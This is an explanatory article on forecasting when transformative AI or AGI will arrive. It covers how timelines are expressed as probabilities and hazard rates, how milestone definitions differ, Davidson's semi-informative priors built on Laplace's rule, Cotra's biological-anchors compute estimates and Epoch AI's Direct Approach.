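# Estimating how close transformative AI is: forecasting methods, updating and calibration

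## What is being forecast and how the estimate is written

AI timeline forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated, usually high, level of ability or effect on the world. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effect is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, loosely, AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Current estimates span more than twenty years. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, gives 2027 for AGI. On one standing survey panel, the experts gave a median of 2050 and the superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave a median of 2047. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026) is a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade the 2027 forecast. It warns against comparing these figures directly because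 the forecasters were not predicting the same thing.

### Probabilities over dates

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date of an event, which a forecaster can describe by giving credences for a series of dates. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave three for the arrival of transformative AI: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI, a research institute, quotes these figures in a review of forecasts from around 2022. The remaining third or so is the probability that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never.

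A fuller timeline has a figure for every year. Take an invented forecaster writing in December 2026:

| Year | Chance that the event comes in that year | Chance that it has come by the year's end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 12% | 22% | 12 ÷ 90 = 13.3% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% | 10 ÷ 78 = 12.8% |
| 2030 | 7% | 39% | 7 ÷ 68 = 10.3% |

Suppose the third column later reaches 50% in 2033 and 61% in 2040, and levels off at 95%. The *median* is then 2033, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Headlines tend to report only the median, which is easy to misread. The most likely single year in this example is 2028, and there is no average date because there is a 5% chance that the event never happens.

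The *10% date*, 2027 in this example, matters more to anyone who has to be ready in time, and it need not move with the median. In Epoch AI's table, a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts has a 10% date of 2029 and a median of 2059. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which infers the necessary computing power from brains and evolution, has 2031 and 2052. Judged by medians the model is the more aggressive of the two, by seven years; judged by 10% dates it is the survey, by two. (Epoch AI interpolated some of its entries, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.)

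The last column gives the *hazard rate*, which is the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. It equals the year's probability divided by the probability remaining at the start of that year. If 2027 and 2028 pass without the event, the forecaster's probability for 2029 rises from 10% to 12.8%, but her median also moves later. Only 78% of the original probability remains, and half of that is 39%. Adding the 22% she had assigned to the two years that passed gives 61%, which the original curve reached in 2040. Her median is now seven years later, although she has learned only that the event did not occur in 2027 or 2028.

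Hazard rates also reveal opinions that a list of dates hides. Taken at face value, Karnofsky's three points imply a hazard of about 2.4% a year between 2036 and 2060 and about 1% a year after that. A falling hazard like this reflects the view that if current methods have not worked by mid-century, something harder probably stands in the way. Epoch AI interprets the long tails of some older models similarly, as futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen.

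Most evidence is richer than an uneventful year, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change it calls for. The rule is simplest in odds, where a credence of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the credence before the evidence, and the *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the claim that AI will take over most software engineering within two years, and then a new model completes a week-long programming project unaided. She estimates that such a result had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and her credence rises to 3/7, or about 43%. A colleague who started at 5% and accepts the same ratio moves from 1:19 to 3:19, or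 about 14%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of three because they started with different priors. If the result had been equally probable either way, neither should have changed their estimate, however impressive the result looked. Nearly all the difficulty in this method is in choosing the 60% and the 20%.

### The milestones in use

A forecaster first has to describe precisely the event being forecast, which is called a *milestone*. People who talk about "timelines" have quite different milestones in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, lists several: the development of a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart, or months apart if AI research speeds itself up enough.

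A forecast of "AGI" needs to specify a definition, because the term has several. The writer Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* traces it from its popularisation in the early 2000s, when Ben Goertzel included self-understanding in it, to today's more commercial definitions. OpenAI's mission statement describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can generate $100 billion in profits. A company could plausibly earn that much from a system that doesn't meet the mission statement's definition, or earn far less from one that does. More technical terms also have conflicting definitions. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI counts as high-level machine intelligence once it matches or beats a typical person in most professions, while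 AI Impacts uses the same term for something much harder to achieve.

The most important current forecasts use the milestones below. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts and superforecasters. Metaculus is a public forecasting platform. The AI Futures Project is the small group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Milestone | Who uses it | What it requires | What decides whether it has arrived |
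|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | AI brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution; it may lack many human abilities | Effects on the world |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasibility; adoption does not count |
| AGI | LEAP | AI outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee's summary) | Agreement among most of the panel |
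| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | One system passes a text-based Turing test, does well on a language-reasoning test and on school-leavers' mathematics, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Performance on the listed tests |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car through a robot, and scores highly on expert questions and programming problems | Performance on the listed tests |
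| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | The company's preference |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | The company's preference |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Comparison with top experts |

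AC and SAR need careful reading because their definitions compare AI working alone with people working alone. For example, a company's engineers might produce one unit of software a month without AI, its AIs one and a half without engineers, and the two together six. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AIs, so it has reached AC, but the engineers still multiply its output by four. The short description in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), "full automation of coding", suggests a more advanced stage. The fuller definition is the same in substance in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August post by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), although the group changed how it estimates the milestone's date between the two updates.

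The definition of TED-AI has been less stable. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it in one place as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and in another as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The two definitions are close, but automating a job also requires reliability over weeks, access to the employer's systems and an acceptable price, none of which follows from beating an expert at each task separately.

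### Choices that move the date

The largest of these differences is between capability and deployment. AI Impacts tells its respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A forecaster of transformative AI has to include adoption, because AI can't cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution until people use it. Adoption could take a long time. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the effects of AI already in use would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets even if all technical progress stopped. That estimate is a rough judgement, and very capable AI might shorten the delay by doing some of the work of adoption itself, but a forecaster still has to add some lag or explain why there would be none.

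Shopping shows the gap on a small scale, since AI agents could do it but few customers had used them for it. In 2025 Benaich's team predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by agents, and that spending on agent advertising would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records both predictions as wrong, while noting one founder's claim of roughly $1 billion in annual transactions.

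Performance on ordinary work inside a company that already has the system falls between a test result and wide adoption. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real use at OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends suggest. He measures this with the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. He finds that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the benchmark predicted. If he is right, the date when AI can do a month's work is later for an office than for a test suite.

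The first system to do a job may be far too expensive to use, and definitions differ on whether it counts. AI Impacts requires machines to be cheaper than workers, the LEAP definition allows up to five times the human cost, and Metaculus requires only a first system, at any price. Suppose the first capable system charges $10,000 for work that a person does for $500, and the price then halves every eight months. It falls to five times the human cost after sixteen months and to the human cost after nearly three years, so the three definitions give three different dates for the same technology. Dates can also differ because a system that a company keeps to itself could satisfy SAR, while Metaculus asks about one that has been announced.

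Finally, a forecast can be *unconditional*, about what will happen, or *conditional*, about what would happen if nobody slowed development down. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown and 15% if there is one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%. Her unconditional credence is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 15%, or 48%. She could therefore report either 70% or 48% for the same date, depending on which kind of forecast she is giving.

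For some time, the AI Futures Project left unclear whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of the authors were assuming there would be none. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Their November forecasts, which have much shorter timelines, keep a similar condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is reasonable because the November post argues for a pause, and without the condition, a forecaster who hopes to bring about a slowdown would have to predict her own success. But the condition makes the forecasts harder to grade. A serious slowdown would leave them neither right nor wrong, and people could disagree about whether a few weeks' halt at one company counts as "substantial".

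Readers can also miss a condition attached to a forecast, such as the one behind the 2050 date in the LEAP result. According to Lee, the experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is their median *given* that this happens. Someone who held both opinions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050.

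### Forecasts without a definition

The State of AI Report has come out every year since 2018, and its team publicly grades the previous year's predictions, which few forecasters do. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Eight of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition describe an observable event, such as a rule from Visa or Mastercard on who is liable for an AI agent's purchases. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The only explanation Lee found for it was a remark that progress is so fast that the team expects AGI in that year, and Lee judged it the only one of the nine that nobody could grade.

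Readers have been supplying their own definition of AGI. etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, an article on a Hong Kong finance site, said that AI surpassing the broad intelligence of humans would formally arrive in 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, had already predicted the opposite in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, using the same term: "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)". Without a shared definition, both sides may be able to claim at the end of 2027 that the same facts prove them right.

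A forecaster who is unsure how to define AGI can name three definitions and give a probability for each, so that readers learn something whatever happens. Lee sets out a defence of leaving the term undefined. The line may be more of an anniversary flourish than a measurement, and because nobody agrees on what AGI is, the choice of definition partly determines the answer. A strict definition pushes the date out and a loose one lets people say that AGI is already here, so leaving it open might be the honest course. The same list contains a candidate definition close to SAR, a prediction that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research on equal time and compute. Lee rates this hard to grade because somebody must decide what "beat" means, but a dispute over that would at least be about an experiment.

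Anthropic's official forecast falls somewhere between. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. That description rules out a lot, but it doesn't include a specific task or test. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author had to define the phrase in checkable terms before explaining why he doubted the forecast.

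A numerical test solves the problem only if people agree beforehand what a pass would mean. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks begun by the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Its puzzles are meant to be easy for people and unlike anything in a model's training data. For example, a new model might score 60% on such a test with a standard harness (the software around a model that manages what it sees and remembers) and 95% with one its developer designed. The developer could cite the higher score to announce AGI, and a critic could cite the lower one to deny it.

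The two could agree on both numbers and still disagree about AGI, unless someone had settled beforehand which harness counts and what score is enough. No score on these puzzles could meet the other definitions either. The LEAP panel's definition is about ordinary tasks and what it costs to automate them, but Chollet has little interest in that kind of automation, which he thinks memorisation can achieve. Sun guesses in her essay that a company would claim AGI, perhaps after doing very well on a set of benchmarks, that everyone would argue over whether it counted, and that the outside world would look much the same as the day before.

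### Whether a milestone is forecastable

A few questions, put to the wording before anyone attaches a date to it, catch most of these failures:

- Can two people who disagree about AI name in advance an observation that both would accept as settling the matter?
- Does the wording fix the conditions, such as cost, permitted software, and whether a company's unreleased system counts?
- Will somebody actually make the observation, and by when?
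- If the forecast is conditional, will anyone be able to tell whether the condition held?
- Would the answer still matter to the person who asked?

"AGI 2027" fails the first question. The prediction about shopping agents easily passes the first four, but it was never a forecast of AGI. On the last question, precision and importance conflict. Metaculus's weakly general AI is precise because it names particular tests, including a 1984 video game, but a system could pass them all without changing anyone's working life. Transformative AI matters by definition, but people living through its first years might not agree that it had begun. AC and SAR fall between the two. They are clearly important, but no company is likely to dismiss its engineers to test whether it has reached them. Forecasters are therefore also predicting someone's judgement that the milestone has been reached, and should say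 whose judgement it is.

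## Setting a starting probability from the record of past attempts

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to update a probability on new evidence, but they need another way to choose the starting probability. The two people in the earlier software example started at 20% and 5%, and the rule can't show which was more sensible. One way to choose a starting probability is to look at the history of the field. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded AI research, and have not yet succeeded.

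### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely an unbroken run of results is to continue, using the sunrise as his example. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a constant but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). The same answer comes from adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

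For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives the next year a 1/(n + 2) probability of success. With 70 failures from 1956 to 2026, that is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance that the next ten years all fail is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 12%.

In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, points out that anyone in 1956 could have known better, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule leaves this knowledge out, which Davidson compares to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. The rule lowers its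 estimate only in response to the failures since 1956, and because the estimate started much too high, it is still too high after seventy years of failure.

The early figures also depend on how long a trial lasts, and nobody has a principled way to choose that length. Lengthening the trial to two years lowers the chance of success in the first decade from 91% to 83%, while shortening it to a month raises the chance to 99%.

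### Replacing the one half

Davidson keeps Laplace's assumption of a constant but unknown chance and changes the starting value. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and learns only two things each year, what resources went into AI research and whether AGI has arrived. He calls the probability this person should assign to AGI arriving a *semi-informative prior*.

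The main input is the *first-trial probability*, f, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. For any other value:

chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures = 1/(1/f + n)

chance of no success in m further trials = (b + n)/(b + n + m), where b = 1/f − 1

The forecaster starts with one imaginary success and b imaginary failures. The number b is also her initial median waiting time. With f = 1/300, b is 299, so in 1956 she would have given AGI even odds of arriving within 299 years. After seventy years without AGI, her probability that it arrives in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

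| First-trial probability f | Chance of AGI in the first ten years, seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's estimate to less than a seventh of what it was but barely change the estimate in the bottom row, because someone who expected AGI to take about a thousand years learns almost nothing from the first seventy. The long record of failure is therefore a good reason to reject very high estimates, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is far off than people often assume. With one trial a year since 1956, no value of f can push the ten-year figure above 12.5%. But anyone who puts the figure at 1% must already have thought in 1956 that the problem would take centuries, and they need reasons for that other than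 the failures since then.

The formulas also assume a single imaginary success, and this number controls how fast the estimate falls. Davidson allows other values, v, and replaces n with n/v in the first formula. If a forecaster starts at f = 1/100 and sees fifty failures, her estimate for the next year falls to 1/150 with v = 1, to 1/600 with v = 0.1, and only to 1/105 with v = 10. Fifty failures are not very surprising if the chance of success is 1% a year, so a fall to 1/600 seems excessive, but they should lower the estimate by more than they do with v = 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and within that range the choice matters little when f is low.

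### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Because f determines the result, most of the argument is about how to set it. Davidson looks at several *reference classes*, sets of past cases that AGI might belong with, and considers what probability each suggests for a single year of research.

He considers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build the most informative class. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. On an optimistic reading, this supports an f of 1/50, or even odds within about fifty years. His more cautious reading is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance within a century, because the list leaves out fields that failed and AGI may be harder than most items on it. He thinks a figure below 1/3000 would be too dismissive of a field with this much talent and money.

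Another reference class suggests an upper limit for f. Scientific fields were pursuing perhaps ten potentially transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a first-trial probability above 1/100, we should expect more of them to arrive per decade than Davidson finds believable. He also calculates that f should be below about 1/130 if only two developments have ever transformed work and society on the scale people expect of AGI. The best data come from mathematics, where AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. But Davidson gives this class the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

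He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all four arguments weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Setting f this way at least solves the problem of how long a trial should be. If a forecaster first decides that AGI had a 10% chance in its first twenty years, she can count in months or years and get nearly the same answer, because a shorter trial gets a smaller f.

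### When to start counting

The choice of 1956 as the starting date looks arbitrary. Philosophers were trying to represent rational thought in symbols by about 1650, and people have always wanted to automate their work. On the other hand, computing power comparable to a human brain's cost more than a billion dollars until about 2000, so attempts before then may have had no chance of succeeding.

Davidson tested how these start dates affect the probability of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020. With f = 1/300, starting in 2000 gives 4.8%, starting in 1956 gives 4.2% and starting in 1650 gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC gives 0.2% if every year counts equally. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability rises to about 3%.

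The start date matters more when f is high, because past failures then lower the estimate more. With f = 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate from 8.9% to 12%. The start date is not independent of f, however, since the first formula uses only the sum 1/f + n. Adding 139 failures before 1956 to an f of 1/100 gives exactly the same forecasts as starting in 1956 with an f of 1/239. A forecaster who thinks the earlier centuries should count can therefore lower f instead of choosing an earlier start date.

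### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved a few people and very little computing power, so it seems odd to count it the same as a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses a percentage because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI needs. If each researcher-year counted equally, the field's rapid growth would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, and nobody knows enough to justify so narrow a forecast.

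To set f for the new trials, he supposes that the original yearly figure suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown at around 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so each year contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps. The seventy years of failure to 2026 therefore count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten years count as about 25. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5%, nearly twice the 2.6% from counting calendar years. The estimate is higher because the 299 imaginary failures that represent the initial scepticism stay fixed while the actual failures and the opportunities both increase, so that scepticism has less weight.

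Counting trials by compute (the amount of computation used to develop a system) can raise the estimate further. Each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used for any one system. Davidson starts with the amount of compute a dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, so the largest amount of compute had grown by almost 18 orders of magnitude. He expected falling prices to add two more by 2036, and higher spending to add one if the largest run then cost $100 million or four if it cost $100 billion.

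He also needs to convert between research and compute. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. With f = 1/300, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending grows slowly and 13% if it grows fast, compared with 4.2% if he counts calendar years instead.

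These increases depend on growth continuing. If the number of researchers levels off, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total and so contains fewer trials. Growth that has already happened without producing AGI lowers the probability, so a forecaster in 2026 who reuses Davidson's figures has to count everything spent since 2020 as failed trials instead of future opportunities.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum post about his work, suggested counting the people interested in AGI timelines. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival, so a person picked at random should expect it soon. But this assumes that interest keeps growing until AGI arrives. Someone during an earlier boom could have reasoned the same way and wrongly concluded that AGI was near.

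### Davidson's results

His estimates for the chance of AGI by 2036, made from the standpoint of the end of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central and high figures for compute put half their weight on a late start date, so not all of the increase comes from counting compute.

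To combine the rows, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted these weights by Bayes' rule, because versions of the model that assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020 have predicted worse than those that did not. The same adjustment works for uncertainty about f. Suppose a forecaster begins with equal weight on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After the failures to 2020, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%, and her chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed fixed. The failures are mainly evidence against an f as high as 1/10, and they hardly distinguish 1/100 from 1/1000.

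Davidson's combined estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical inputs gave 1% and 5%, and more aggressive ones gave 18% and 35%. In its review of forecasting models, Epoch AI rated Davidson's the best of those that rely on broad historical patterns, though its staff gave more weight to Cotra's biological anchors. According to Epoch AI, Davidson's distribution does not reach 10% until 2044 and has a median after 2100.

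Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, mostly because eleven years would be left instead of sixteen. AGI had not arrived by then, so 4.6% is the better figure for someone who accepts the rest of his inputs.

### Objections to the method

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, called the method useless because there is no clear "first trial" that anyone could give a sensible probability. It's true that nobody could have built AGI in 1957, whatever the value of f, because too many things had to come first. Davidson also tried versions of the model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These make early success very unlikely, but if the chance of AGI over the first hundred years is kept the same, their estimates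 are within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades. With f = 1/300, requiring two achievements raises the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 5.4%.

This defence works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If a forecaster is sure that three unrelated ones remain, and people have pursued each since 1956, then even Laplace's generous rule gives only a 0.8% chance by 2036, because all three have to happen by then. That forecaster has a real reason for a low estimate, but it comes from studying AI rather than from counting the years without success.

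The reference classes are harder to defend. Every event belongs to many classes, and no formula picks the right one. Davidson's reviewers proposed others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would presumably give a much lower f. Another reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same prior ought to work for mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson set his ceiling of 1/100 to prevent absurd results of this kind, but he put little trust in the exact number. He suggested a better test, collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and seeing how well the method would have predicted them, but his report does not carry it out.

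The most common complaint is that the method ignores nearly everything people know about AI. It treats a year in which AI learned to write software the same as a year without progress, as long as AGI did not arrive in either. Davidson replies that he is offering a prior for forecasters to update on the evidence he left out. In 2021 he thought that some of this evidence pointed to earlier dates, and that some pointed to later ones because the systems of the time were clearly not close to AGI. Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, compare Davidson's 8% by 2036 with 18% from biological anchors and 25% from a survey of AI researchers.

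The reply is sound as far as it goes, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be. Starting from the ten-year figures for 2026, a forecaster needs a likelihood ratio of about 17 to reach 50% if her f was 1/100, 37 if it was 1/300 and 107 if it was 1/1000. Suppose she sees three independent results, each three times as probable if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is not. Their combined likelihood ratio is 27, which takes her to 62%, 42% or 20%, depending on f. If the three results all came from the same new model, they would not be independent, and she should update less.

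She also has to avoid using the same fact twice. If she has counted compute as trials, her prior already reflects its rapid growth, and she can't cite that growth again as evidence that AGI is near. The prior is also not quite as independent of later knowledge as the story of the isolated observer suggests. Davidson says he sometimes adjusted his inputs according to whether the resulting probabilities looked reasonable, and he made those judgments in 2021.

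A more practical limit is that judgements about "ambitious technology" are too coarse to give one f for an Automated Coder and another for AI that beats top experts at everything, although the two could arrive years apart. The method also works badly for anyone who thinks she knows roughly how much compute would be enough. Suppose she is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ operations of training and 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ would be enough. If each factor of ten counts as a trial, the formulas put more than half of the probability below 10²³, although she has no reason to favour the bottom of her range. In such cases, Davidson recommends a distribution that spreads the probability evenly across the powers of ten.

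## Estimating the computing power that would be needed

One way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to estimate how much computation it would take and when somebody will be able to afford that much. Ajeya Cotra's "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors" (2020), a long draft report for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to do this. Its milestone is a "transformative model", a single trained AI model that would amount to transformative AI if many copies of it ran at once. It measures computation in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

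Epoch AI's guide to the report gives several reasons for focusing on computation. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and began to outperform their rivals only when researchers had far more computing power. Computation is also easier to measure than data or ideas. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable could serve as a rough latest date for building it by cleverer methods too.

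### The biological anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. The answer depends on what counts as producing a brain, and each interpretation gives an *anchor*, an estimate of the training computation a developer would need with the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
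|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
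| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on direct counts of operations. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's operations per second by a billion, roughly the number of seconds in 32 years, and adjusts the result. Cotra gave it little weight because human designs are rarely as efficient as nature's. It also implied a substantial chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II*, would already have been transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny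 worm.

The three neural network anchors multiply the processing power of a brain-sized model by the amount of experience it needs. To estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs, Cotra used *scaling laws*, which are curves fitted to past results that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training computation. She also had to choose a length for each example, the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

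A long task doesn't always need a long horizon. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a model that learns to add one good sentence to a half-finished essay. It can write a whole essay by repeating that step, so it never has to train on complete essays. Choosing a research programme might need a long horizon, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and it ranges over nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

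If each anchor is treated as a single number, the cumulative weight is 30% at the genome anchor and 60% at the medium-horizon anchor. The median requirement is therefore the medium-horizon figure, about 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021.

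### When somebody could afford it

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

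*Effective compute* combines these trends in one number, the training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a fixed date. For example, 10²⁶ operations with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 equal an effective compute of 10²⁷ operations in 2020 terms.

Cotra's combined rates imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. The largest training run in 2025 used about 10²⁶ operations, which is 8.5 orders of magnitude below the median requirement. Closing that gap would take 22 years, until 2047. This estimate leaves out her limits on spending and prices, and any gains in algorithms before 2025, but its result is close to hers.

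Cotra's full calculation in 2020 gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) summarised this result as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050, and explained why she had since moved to earlier dates. She thought the model's probability was too high for the near future, because of unforeseen obstacles, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would find methods that did not depend on scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

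### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the computing power needed from measurements of language models instead of from biology. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its work from a person's. They consider a judge who reads a text word by word and uses Bayes' rule to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. Each word has a likelihood ratio, usually close to 1. The judge can identify a weak model within a paragraph, but might need a whole book to identify a strong one.

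How fast the evidence builds up depends on the gap between the model's probabilities for the next word and the frequencies in human writing, known as the *KL divergence*. Scaling laws predict how this gap shrinks with more training. As an invented example, suppose the judge starts at even odds and wants odds of 100 to 1. If the average word multiplies the odds by 1.01, she needs about 460 words. For her to need 4,600 words, the gap must be one tenth as large. If every tenfold increase in training computation shrinks the gap by 30%, reaching that point takes between six and seven more orders of magnitude of computation.

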